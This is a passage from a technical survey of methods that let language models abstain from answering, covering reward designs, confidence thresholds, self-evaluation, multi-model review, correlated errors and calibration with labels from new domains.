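*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GracefulRL, which trains a model on ordinary math problems, with no unanswerable questions, and lets it abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention *c* points and a wrong answer 0. A model that will be right with probability *p* should therefore answer when *p* exceeds *c*. Setting *c* = 0.8 gives the same threshold as a penalty of *k* = 4.

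This reward specifies the right behavior, but standard training can fail to produce it. Early in training, a model may get only 20% of the problems right. If *c* is 0.4, abstaining on everything earns twice as much as answering everything, so the model abstains more and more. Once it almost always abstains, it rarely produces right answers for training to reinforce, and the updates that might restore answering shrink towards zero. When Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a standard algorithm at *c* = 0.4, the model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

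GracefulRL avoids this by maximizing a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − *c*) · log P(right) + *c* · log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm gives more weight to rare successes, so a model that seldom succeeds still has a strong incentive to answer. Suppose a model abstains from a problem 99% of the time and answers it correctly the other 1%. With *c* = 0.4, doubling the share of correct answers to 2% raises the average reward by only 0.006 but raises the new quantity by 0.42.

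The formula implies that this incentive has a drawback, which is that it encourages some guesses the original reward would discourage. If a model has a fixed chance *p* of solving a problem and *p* is below *c*, its best policy under the original reward is to abstain every time, but under the new one it is to attempt a share (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of cases. With *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2, the model should guess a quarter of the time.

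The method worked well in mathematics. Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B model on five values of *c* together, each with its own instruction, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for *c* = 0.8. On AIME competition problems, the cautious setting reduced the share of problems answered wrongly from 79.1% at *c* = 0 to 8.9%, while the share answered correctly fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

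They then tested the model on 8,220 AbstentionBench questions, which cover all six of the benchmark's reasons for abstaining. Its F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. Qwen's own instruction-tuned 4B model scored 0.590.

The instructions clearly changed the model's behavior outside mathematics, but the evidence that it abstained on the right questions is weaker. Since 44.7% of the test questions are unanswerable, a system that declined every question would have an F1 of about 0.62 over the whole set, higher than the instruction-tuned model and not far below GracefulRL's best result. The benchmark also includes mathematics, and it counts an abstention on a solvable problem as an error even if the problem is too hard for the model, which is when GracefulRL trains it to abstain. The study also detected abstentions differently for the two models, matching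 GracefulRL's fixed phrase exactly but using a language model to judge the other model's replies.

### Rewarding reasoning that stops early

A reasoning model may notice that a question lacks information and then answer anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that on questions the models should decline, they first mentioned missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning. They then kept reasoning, often trying out solutions. People who took a similar test spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

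Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore penalized whatever reasoning came after that first mention. If the reasoning has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to note that something is missing, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

Suppose a model writes in sentence 5 that a price is missing and correctly abstains. It earns 0.92 points if it stops after sentence 6 and 0.63 if it continues to sentence 20. A model could also raise its reward by delaying its first mention of the missing information, but the four trained models did not do this.

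Abstention recall rose by 17.5 percentage points on average (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%), and reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, which suggests limited over-abstention, although the study doesn't report how often the models declined those questions.

The training rewarded correct responses as well as short reasoning. Abstaining on an unanswerable question counted as correct, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. A comparison model trained on correctness alone also abstained more, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. A plain penalty on length also improved abstention but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The new reward's clearest advantage over direct training is therefore that it saves computation. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so the experiment did not test abstention in a new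 domain.

### Training for accuracy and leaving abstention to a threshold

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether a model needs to learn to abstain. They train a model only to answer correctly, using the same binary reward that suppresses abstention. They then fit a probe or another confidence score to the trained model and withhold answers that score below a threshold.

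Their argument depends on separating two ways of reducing errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 40 questions, 32 of which it originally got wrong, and answers the other 60. Training also corrects a net 3 of those 60 answers. That leaves 50 − 32 − 3 = 15 errors among 60 answers, a risk of 25%. The 32 errors avoided by declining reflect how well the model chooses when to abstain, while the other 3 come from better answering, which doesn't require training in abstention.

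Zhang and colleagues applied this analysis to TruthRL on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three factual datasets. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have gotten 84.3% wrong. For a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, set to give the same coverage, the figure was 84.6%. On average, TruthRL was no better than the threshold at choosing what to decline, and its lower risk came from better answers.

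The next table gives average risk over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Within each row, all three systems have the same coverage. UCPO is another reinforcement method for abstention that adjusts its rewards during training.

| Method that trains abstention | Its risk | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
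| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on the untrained model. TruthRL came close to the accuracy-trained model with a probe, which had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining. Most of the probed model's advantage came from Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models.

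The stronger argument for the threshold is that a developer can adjust it at any time, whereas changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 and retraining usually changed coverage by less than 5 points. GracefulRL weakens this argument, because one trained model can follow instructions for several levels of caution. Arora and colleagues also found that GracefulRL beat a thresholded confidence score in mathematics, but the model had learned to state that score in words, and they did not try a probe. Zhang and colleagues did not include GracefulRL in their comparison, so it is unclear which approach is better.

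A separate threshold doesn't solve the problem of a new domain either. Zhang and colleagues leave other kinds of task to future work, and the probe studies described earlier found that a threshold can give very different coverage and risk on each new dataset. However, a developer who obtains graded questions from the new domain can reset a threshold without retraining the model.

### Why some studies find transfer and others do not

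Model size explains little of the disagreement. Abstention fell most in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but that model had abstained often before training, so it was not too small to abstain. Abstain-R1 is only twice as large and improved on PopQA. Nobody can yet isolate the effect of size, because Zhou and colleagues did not report a reinforcement-trained 7B model on the new datasets, and the other studies used different data and rewards.

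Broad training data seem neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer to new domains. Song and colleagues reported transfer after adding only math problems, while Abstain-R1 was trained on questions from 12 datasets and did not improve on MMLU. MMLU's multiple-choice format can't fully explain this, because Abstain-R1 improved on PopQA questions in the same format.

The results fit better with the idea that abstention carries over when the reason for abstaining stays the same. Zhou and colleagues' supervised 7B model learned to notice when a passage lacks an answer and improved most on SQuAD 2.0, which requires the same skill. TruthRL learned to decline questions about facts it didn't know, and did so on other factual datasets but hardly at all in mathematics. Abstain-R1's gain on PopQA and GracefulRL's results on AbstentionBench suggest that some caution can also carry over from one reason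 for abstaining to another, though GracefulRL's prompt included instructions on how to abstain and how careful to be.

A model trained with a reward that does not suit the data can fail to abstain in a new domain, even when the reason for abstaining is the same. TimeQA and SQuAD 2.0 share a reason for abstaining, but after reinforcement training on one, the 1.5B model declined only 11 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in the other. R-Tuning instead abstained too often, declining 91% of the GSM8K problems but at most 64% of the questions in CRAG, its training domain. Testing only on the training domain would have missed the extent of both failures.

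## Abstaining by asking the model again or asking other models

Many developers cannot retrain a language model or read its activations, but they can ask it again. They can have the model check its own answer, state its confidence, answer the same question several times or respond to another model's objections. These methods need only text or output probabilities, though most require extra calls (a call is one prompt and its reply). Their common weakness is that a model may repeat the same wrong answer, and several models may agree on it.

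### Asking whether the answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a score called P(True). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true." Because there are only two possible replies, this probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer, as the probability of the original answer is.

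P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones for a 52-billion-parameter model across trivia, story completion, arithmetic, math problems and code. Putting worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped, but each attempt required a call to the model.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, add an option for rejecting every attempt:

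1. Sample four answers and remove duplicates.
2. List them as lettered options, followed by "None of the above," and record the probability of each letter.
3. Pick the most probable answer, ignoring "None of the above."
4. Ask in a separate prompt whether that answer is correct, and record the probability of "yes."
5. Subtract the probability of "None of the above" from the probability of "yes."

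The score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "None of the above", so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a score of 0.5. Ren and colleagues' procedure takes at least six model calls. On TruthfulQA, it achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.75 with Google's PaLM 2, compared with 0.50 for the answer's own length-adjusted probability. Including "None of the above" helps most when the score comes from the multiple-choice step alone, where it raised ROC-AUC from 0.53 to 0.73. Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing an option with "none of the above" made their models less accurate and less well calibrated. Ren and colleagues avoid most of that harm because their system never gives "None of the above" as its answer.

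Self-evaluation works much better on some models than on others. With GPT-3, none of the scores that Ren and colleagues could compute exceeded 0.52. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) tested P(True) on OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and found a ROC-AUC between 0.46 and 0.54 on three datasets. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) likewise found that language models struggle to choose among their own answers. A developer therefore has to check the score on each model. Even a useful score needs a threshold, and Moon's threshold carried over poorly from TriviaQA to PopQA.

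### Training a model to evaluate itself

Chen and colleagues' own method, ASPIRE, teaches self-evaluation with soft prompts. A soft prompt is a list of trainable numbers that the model processes like extra words before its input, while its own parameters stay fixed. Training has three steps:

1. Train one soft prompt to improve the model's answers on a dataset.
2. Generate ten answers to each training question and grade them.
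3. Train another soft prompt to make the model predict "correct" or "wrong" after a question and answer.

The confidence score is 0.75 times the logarithm of the answer's length-adjusted probability plus 0.25 times the logarithm of the probability of "correct." Once the model has generated an answer, computing the score takes only one more pass through the network, which is much less computation than generating another answer.

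With OPT-2.7B, ASPIRE's ROC-AUC was 0.80 on CoQA, a set of conversations about passages, 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.83 on SQuAD. On the same adapted model, the best confidence scores that needed no further training reached 0.75, 0.82 and 0.77. P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is correct, stayed between 0.49 and 0.56, so ASPIRE's training provided a signal of correctness that the question alone did not.

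But Chen and colleagues trained and tested each pair of soft prompts on the same dataset, so these results provide no evidence about a new domain. They also used 50,000 training questions per dataset. With 1,000 training questions on CoQA, ASPIRE's ROC-AUC was 0.67, below the 0.71 that semantic entropy achieved on the original model without any training.

### A stated number, or another model's probability

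A single prompt can ask a model for both an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, so this signal needs no extra call. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, compared this stated confidence with a surrogate score on 12 sets of questions covering law, medicine, physics, common sense and other subjects. For the surrogate score, they gave the same question to Llama 2 70B, an open model, and used the probability of its answer as the confidence in the closed model's answer. This takes one call to each model. The table gives average ROC-AUC.

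| Confidence score | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2's probability | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

GPT-4's stated confidence scores were too coarse to rank answers well. It used only eight different values and gave 0.9 for half of the questions. Adding 0.1% of Llama's probability broke the ties and raised GPT-4's ROC-AUC to 0.69.

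The surrogate helped GPT-3.5 a great deal and GPT-4 hardly at all. Llama isn't given the other model's answer, so its score doesn't depend on that answer. The score roughly measures how hard the question is for Llama. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a surrogate works better when the two models get the same questions right. On TruthfulQA, Llama's probability ranked GPT-4's answers less accurately than GPT-4's own stated confidence did (0.54 against 0.67). In a domain where the closed model is accurate and the surrogate isn't, a surrogate score would make the system decline many questions it could answer.

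### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can also sample several answers and use the share that match the most common one as a confidence score. If four answers out of five agree, the score is 0.8. This takes five calls to the model but doesn't need output probabilities. Agreement was one of the inputs that made Chauhan and colleagues' calibrators better than word probabilities alone.

In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agreement on questions that come with passages of evidence. In their sample from FaithEval, a benchmark with inadequate or misleading passages, the right response to every question was to abstain. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a rule based on agreement abstained on only 16% of these questions, probably because the model answered from memory. If the passages discuss a famous company without naming its chief executive, for example, the model may give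 the same remembered name every time.

The Twin Worlds method weakens that cue. A program makes three versions of the question and passages, replacing the names with different invented ones each time. The model answers the original and all three versions, which takes four calls per question, and the program then changes the invented names in the answers back to the original names. With the paper's threshold of 0.60, the system answers only if at least two of the three translated answers match the model's answer to the original question. It abstained on 70% of the FaithEval questions.

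The comparison shows that agreement misses this type of error, but it doesn't show that changing names is the only remedy. A model that judged whether the passages were sufficient abstained on 71%, but it was far too cautious on MIRAGE, a collection of open-domain questions, and declined half of them. On HotpotQA, agreement and Twin Worlds performed almost equally well with GPT-5.1, and both abstained on about 1% of questions or fewer.

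### Reviewers and challengers

Asking a different model might reveal an error that the first one keeps repeating. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to do this.

In Cooperate, a model proposes an answer and three reviewers comment on whether it is correct. A judging model then uses the comments to label the answer true or false, and the system abstains if the label is "false." The reviewers can be three other models, for a total of five calls. The model that proposed the answer can also write all three reviews, after writing background passages focused on facts, common sense and mathematics, for a total of eight calls.

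Compete challenges the model's answer with a paragraph that argues for a different one. For a multiple-choice question, a program picks one of the other options at random and a model writes a paragraph supporting it. The original model then answers again with that paragraph in its prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore wrong or irrelevant information. The system does this for three alternatives and abstains if the answer changes in most of the trials. The whole process takes seven calls.

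The table shows results for ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5), with coverage and risk calculated from the published scores. In Knowledge Crosswords, the model must find entities that satisfy several linked facts, and in Propaganda it must identify which persuasion tactic a news article uses. The agreement rule used five samples and a threshold tuned on other questions from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement: coverage, risk | Cooperate with itself: coverage, risk | Compete: coverage, risk |
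|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80%, 23% | 64%, 16% | 34%, 5% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 79%, 36% | 30%, 21% | 5%, 13% |
| HellaSwag | 73%, 25% | 46%, 12% | 20%, 6% |
| Propaganda | 79%, 60% | 19%, 32% | 18%, 39% |

Feng and colleagues report that either Cooperate or Compete beat all 11 single-model methods in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They compared accuracy on the answered questions, which a system can raise by answering fewer. On MMLU, Compete chose correctly between answering and abstaining 60% of the time, compared with 74% for agreement. ChatGPT got about 70% of those questions right, so answering every question would also have beaten Compete on this measure.

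Compete's caution is still worthwhile if the penalty for errors, *k*, is high enough. At *k* = 1, Compete scores 31 points per hundred MMLU questions and agreement scores 42. At *k* = 9, Compete scores 16 and agreement scores −107. A stricter agreement threshold would also have reduced errors, but Feng and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal coverage.

Whether other models make better reviewers depends on the model they review. On MMLU, Mistral 7B chose correctly between answering and abstaining 71% of the time with other models as reviewers and 56% when it reviewed itself. ChatGPT did better when it reviewed itself (73%) than with other models as reviewers (66%).

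Feng and colleagues present these schemes as safer in new domains because they need no tuning on held-out questions. They have some evidence that tuning is risky, since a model trained to abstain, one of the strongest single-model methods, lost up to 33.8% in abstention accuracy on other datasets or with other models. But a rule without a tuned threshold can also vary widely between domains. Compete's coverage with ChatGPT ranged from 5% to 34%, and with Mistral 7B its share of right choices ranged from 25% to 87.5% across MMLU's 57 subjects.

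### Reconstructing the question

Trace inversion, the method that Gourabathina and colleagues built on their idea that models answer a different question from the one asked, checks the reasoning instead of the answer. The model first writes out its reasoning. A new prompt contains only that reasoning and asks the model to reconstruct the question. Three comparisons between the original and reconstructed questions then vote on whether to abstain:

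- a small model turns both questions into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are
- the answering model judges whether both have the same framing, intent and context
- a separate safety model checks whether the original question supports the reconstructed one

This method calls the answering model three times and each other model once. Gourabathina and colleagues tested it in 2026 on nine datasets with four models, the largest of which was gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the average share of correct choices between answering and abstaining.

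| Signal | Mathematics and knowledge | Comprehension | Bias and misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| Stated confidence | 64% | 48% | 51% |
| True-or-false self-evaluation | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| Compete, with one model | 66% | 53% | 54% |
| Trace inversion | 81% | 70% | 69% |

Trace inversion and all the older signals did worse outside mathematics and knowledge. Trace inversion has a large lead, but the baselines may be unusually weak. The published formula for token probability averages the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, which gives uncertain predictions higher scores. If one token has a probability of 96% and four others have 1% each, the average is −3.7. If all five have 20%, it is −1.6. The versions of Cooperate and Compete in this test also consulted only the answering model, so the results don't show how trace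 inversion compares with asking other models.

The explanation for the method's success is also incomplete. A model can interpret a question correctly and still answer it wrong, in which case the reconstructed question should match the original. Yet trace inversion chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81% of MMLU questions, where most errors are presumably of this kind.

The best way to compare questions also varied by field. Numerical similarity alone was right 84% of the time in mathematics and knowledge but about 60% in the other two fields. The safety model did best on bias and misconceptions, at 75%. A developer who chose one method by testing it in mathematics would have chosen the worst one for questions about bias.

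### Why agreement fails when models share an error

In the earlier example, a patient at Hospital B asks when the stitches come out, and the right answer there is 7 days. If most text on the web says 10, a model that learned from this text would answer "10" in all five samples, so agreement would be perfect. A second model trained on similar text would give the same answer, and would approve the first model's answer if asked to review it.

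The effect on risk depends on how often models fail on the same questions and how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Suppose two models each get 60% of a set of four-option questions right, and the system answers only when they agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of questions. If each also chooses at random among the three wrong options, they choose the same one a third of the time, so they agree on a wrong answer for about 5% of all questions.

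| Errors of the two models | Both right | Same wrong answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both wrong on 16% of questions, same option in a third of these | 36% | 5% | 41% | 13% |
| both wrong on 16%, same option in 60% of these | 36% | 10% | 46% | 21% |
| both wrong on 30%, same option in 60% of these | 50% | 18% | 68% | 26% |

Agreement still reduces risk in the last row, since either model would have a risk of 40% if it answered everything. But a developer who assumed independent errors would expect half the actual risk. Someone without graded answers would also see the higher coverage as an improvement.

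The 60% figure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a separate set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) also found that wrong answers correlate across models. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer keys, because models that gave the same right answer would be marked as sharing an error.

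Choosing models from different companies doesn't prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. They also used some models' answers to grade other models, and each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared errors as right. A strong model reviewing a weaker model's answer would likewise approve errors they share.

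Shared errors can also make a system reject a right answer. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples of Cooperate, a model correctly answers that Chino kills Tony at the end of the film *West Side Story*. Two of the three reviews name Bernardo instead, and the final verdict is "false." In their tests on MMLU, the verdict matched the majority of reviews 84% of the time.

For a specialized domain, the best evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The study used voting to choose answers, not to decide when to abstain, so disagreement among the models may still have been a useful warning,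 though their agreement was a much weaker reason to trust an answer.

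## Experiments that use questions from the new domain

Once a system is in use, its users supply questions from the new domain, and the developer can fit the abstention rule to them. Collecting these questions is easy, but grading the system's answers takes time and sometimes requires an expert. Some methods need no graded answers from the new domain, while others need a few dozen to a few thousand.

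### Setting a threshold from ungraded questions

A handful of questions can be enough to identify their subject, even without graded answers. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) uses this to choose a separate threshold for each subject or mixture of subjects. The paper found that the probabilities of the open model LLaMA-65B were better calibrated on MMLU's 57 subjects together than on most of them individually, because overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others.

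Their method predicts a precision curve, which gives the accuracy of the accepted answers at each threshold. In the ten-question example from the introduction, a threshold of 0.70 gives 100% accuracy on the encyclopaedia questions but 67% on the leaflet questions. A target of 80% accuracy requires a threshold of 0.40 for the encyclopaedia questions and about 0.85 for the leaflet questions. With these two thresholds, the system answers seven questions and gets six right, compared with six answers under the best single threshold.

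Li and colleagues train a second model, the recalibrator, to predict such curves:

1. Mix labeled questions from a few randomly chosen subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history.
2. Run the answering model on the mixture and compute its true precision curve from the grades.
3. Give the recalibrator 20 questions from the mixture, without grades or correct answers.
4. Train it to predict the curve's height at ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. Overestimates of accuracy count five times as much as underestimates.

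The training set contained 20,000 mixtures. For a new set of questions, the recalibrator predicts the ten heights, a program joins them with straight lines, and the developer picks the lowest threshold at which the predicted accuracy meets the target.

The table shows results for a 90% accuracy target on 2,000 new mixtures of MMLU subjects. Success means the chosen threshold actually met the target. The other figure is the share of the model's correct answers that the system still gave.

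| How the threshold was chosen | PaLM2-Large: success, right answers kept | LLaMA-65B: success, right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| one curve for all questions | 64%, 88% | 59%, 51% |
| average of the subjects' curves | 78%, 84% | 80%, 41% |
| 20 graded questions from the mixture | 47%, 86% | 40%, 48% |
| recalibrator, 20 ungraded questions | 85%, 80% | 89%, 39% |
| true curve | 100%, 85% | 100%, 51% |

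Twenty grades were too few to draw a useful curve, whereas the recalibrator had thousands of graded questions from other mixtures. The recalibrator's lead over the averaged subject curves is smaller, at 7 to 9 percentage points, and it kept slightly fewer right answers. Much of this lead may come from deliberately penalizing overestimates more than underestimates. When Li and colleagues penalized both equally, success with PaLM2-Large fell to 68%, below the 78% of the averaged curves.

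The MMLU test also doesn't involve a new domain in the usual sense, because the test mixtures combined subjects that the recalibrator had seen in training. Li and colleagues held out whole domains only in XNLI, a natural language inference dataset with ten genres in 15 languages. On ten held-out combinations of genre and language, the recalibrator succeeded 74% of the time at the 90% target, compared with 63% for either averaged curve. Every genre still appeared in training in some other language, so this test shows transfer only to fairly similar domains. The method also assumes that each question has a single correct answer from a fixed list, and Li and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work.

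A developer can also use ungraded questions from the new domain to reweight the source questions, as in the theory section's example of dates and doses. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) find the weights by turning each question into a list of numbers and training a classifier to tell source questions from new ones. Source questions that the classifier cannot easily distinguish from new ones get more weight. The method then produces a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate. On MMLU, the weighted sets met that rate more reliably than unweighted ones.

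A system could answer whenever the set contains a single option, but the guarantee would not cover the accuracy of those answers. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 90 of 100 questions, and 50 of the sets have only one option. If all ten sets that lack the right answer are among those 50, the system gets 10 of its 50 answers wrong, a risk of 20%.

### Estimating accuracy without grades

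A developer may want to know how accurate the model is in the new domain. To estimate this, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use graded source data to find the score *t* for which the share of answers scoring below *t* equals the share of wrong answers. The share of new-domain answers that score below *t* is then the estimated error rate in that domain.

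The method assumes that the share of answers scoring below *t* also equals the share of wrong answers in the new domain, but in the ten-question example the two shares differ. One encyclopaedia answer in five is wrong, so *t* could be 0.50. One leaflet answer in five scores below 0.50, which gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. Three in five are actually wrong, so the true accuracy is 40%. The average leaflet score, 0.66, is a better estimate.

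Every method has to rely on some assumption of this kind. Garg and colleagues prove that graded source data and ungraded new data determine an arbitrary model's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each answer is to be right in the new domain. In the theory section's example, the system is always right at one hospital and always wrong at the other, but any estimate made without grades would be the same for both.

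In practice the assumption often held well enough. With the better of their two scores, the estimate's average error was 1.6 percentage points on Amazon product reviews and 0.8 points on new collections of ImageNet photographs, compared with 2.4 and 6.0 points when the model's average confidence was used as the estimate. However, the method's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points when the test images showed new subgroups of familiar classes. This case is more worrying for a developer facing an unfamiliar domain. None of the tests involved question answering.

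The method also estimates accuracy over all answers rather than only those above an abstention threshold. A low estimate can be a sign that the model does badly on the new questions, but a developer can't use it to find the threshold that would reduce the risk to the target.

### How many answers to grade

The direct way to check a threshold is to apply it to new questions and grade a random sample of the answers the system gives. If the observed accuracy is *a* and the developer wants to claim an accuracy of at least *a*₀ with one-sided 95% confidence, a normal approximation requires

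*a* − 1.645 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*) ≥ *a*₀

where *n* is the number of graded answers. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ 1.645² × *a*(1 − *a*)/(*a* − *a*₀)²

About 140 graded answers are enough to support a claim of at least 80% accuracy if the observed accuracy is 85%, and about 200 are enough to support a claim of at least 95% if the observed accuracy is 97%. The number required depends mostly on the margin between the observed and claimed accuracy. If the observed accuracy is 82% instead of 85%, supporting the 80% claim takes about 1,000 answers.

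These numbers are somewhat too low, because the approximation is poor when errors are rare. If the true accuracy were only 95%, a sample of 200 answers would contain six or fewer errors about 12% of the time, not 5%. An exact binomial calculation gives roughly 190 answers for the first case and 340 for the second.

Only answered questions count towards *n*, so a system that answers 36% of the new questions, as the 2020 calibrator did on outside data, needs about 390 questions to give 140 answers. The developer must also choose the threshold before grading the sample. Someone who tries many thresholds on the same answers and keeps the loosest one that passes will sometimes pick one that passed by luck.

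Several recent methods use the calculation to choose the threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each candidate threshold and picks the loosest threshold whose bound is within the target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* uses a similar rule and measures how many ARC Challenge labels the rule needs after moving from MMLU-Pro. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's coverage of ARC for a maximum risk of 10%.

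| Labeled ARC questions | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threshold from ARC labels only | 0% | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| threshold from MMLU-Pro and ARC labels pooled | 29% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

Twenty-five ARC labels alone can't show with 95% confidence that a system is at least 90% accurate, even if every answer is right, because a system with a true accuracy of 90% would get 25 answers in a row right about 7% of the time. At least 29 answers without an error are needed. Beyond 50 ARC labels, pooling them with the MMLU-Pro labels did much worse than using them alone, presumably because the harder MMLU-Pro questions kept the threshold too strict. Weighting the MMLU-Pro questions by their resemblance to ARC raised coverage from 29% to 38% without any ARC labels, but using 100 ARC labels did far better.

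The method is meant to guarantee that the error rate exceeds 10% in at most 5% of trials. Even when the calibration and test questions both came from ARC, the rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, depending on the model. The study attributes this to the small calibration set. Chance variation in the test questions may also have contributed, as may keeping the loosest of 100 candidate thresholds.

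A developer may need new labels even when the questions stay the same. When a new prompt asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the old threshold gave a risk of 20% on ARC, twice the target. A threshold fitted to the new prompt lowered the risk to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors for closed models, likewise concludes that developers must calibrate thresholds on representative data.

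### Labels for retraining the answering model

With enough labels, a developer can improve the answers as well as the abstention rule. Kamath and colleagues found that when the extra questions came from a different outside dataset, training a calibrator worked better than retraining the reading model and using MaxProb. The areas under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, were 0.185 for the calibrator and 0.196 for the retrained model. When the questions came from the test domain itself, retraining worked better, with an area of 0.164 compared with 0.179 for the calibrator.

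Questions from the new domain therefore helped the retrained model about five times as much as they helped the calibrator, probably because a calibrator can withhold a wrong answer but can't correct it. Adding 2,000 questions from a dataset to the model's training raised accuracy on that dataset from 39% to 53%, averaged over the five outside datasets. But accuracy rose from 18% to 60% on SearchQA and only from 48% to 51% on TriviaQA, so retraining may have a much smaller advantage in some domains than it does on average.

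### Choosing which questions to label

Two thousand labels may cost too much, and some questions may teach the model more than others. Active learning means letting an algorithm choose which examples people should label. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *ASPEST*, combine it with selective prediction and call the result active selective prediction. The developer has a trained model, all the test inputs without labels, and a budget for labeling some of them. The method has five steps:

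1. Train five copies of the model a little further on the source data. At regular intervals, record each copy's probabilities for every test input, and average all the records. This average is the checkpoint ensemble.
2. Have people label the inputs for which the ensemble's two most probable answers are closest in probability.
3. Train the five copies on the new labels together with the source data, and build a fresh ensemble from the checkpoints of this training.
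4. Find inputs for which the ensemble's top probability is at least 0.9 but below 1. Train the copies on a random sample of these, using the ensemble's probabilities as the targets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, by default after ten rounds. The final ensemble supplies both the answers and the confidence scores.

Labeling the questions where the model's decision was closest tends to raise accuracy, but training on only a few of them also makes the model overconfident. Averaging over checkpoints counteracts this. Step 4 is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. It uses probabilities as targets because some of the predictions will be wrong, and training on them as if they were certain would make the model more overconfident.

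A model trained on handwritten digits was 25% accurate on photographs of house numbers. At 90% accuracy, MaxProb could cover almost none of the photographs, while ASPEST covered 95% of them with 1,000 labels.

None of the six datasets is for question answering. Four contain images and one contains tables of numbers. The only text dataset is Amazon Review, where the model predicts a rating from a product review. With 500 labeled reviews, ASPEST covered 38.4% of reviews at 80% accuracy. An ordinary ensemble of five models covered 34.4% when the labeled reviews were chosen at random and 33.4% when they were the ones where the ensemble was closest to choosing a different rating. Choosing reviews this way therefore didn't help on its own, and ASPEST's advantage must come mostly from the checkpoints and self-training.

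On the house numbers with 100 labels, self-training alone raised the area under the accuracy-coverage curve from 78.6% to 83.8%. Checkpoints alone did not improve it, but combining the two raised it to 88.8%.

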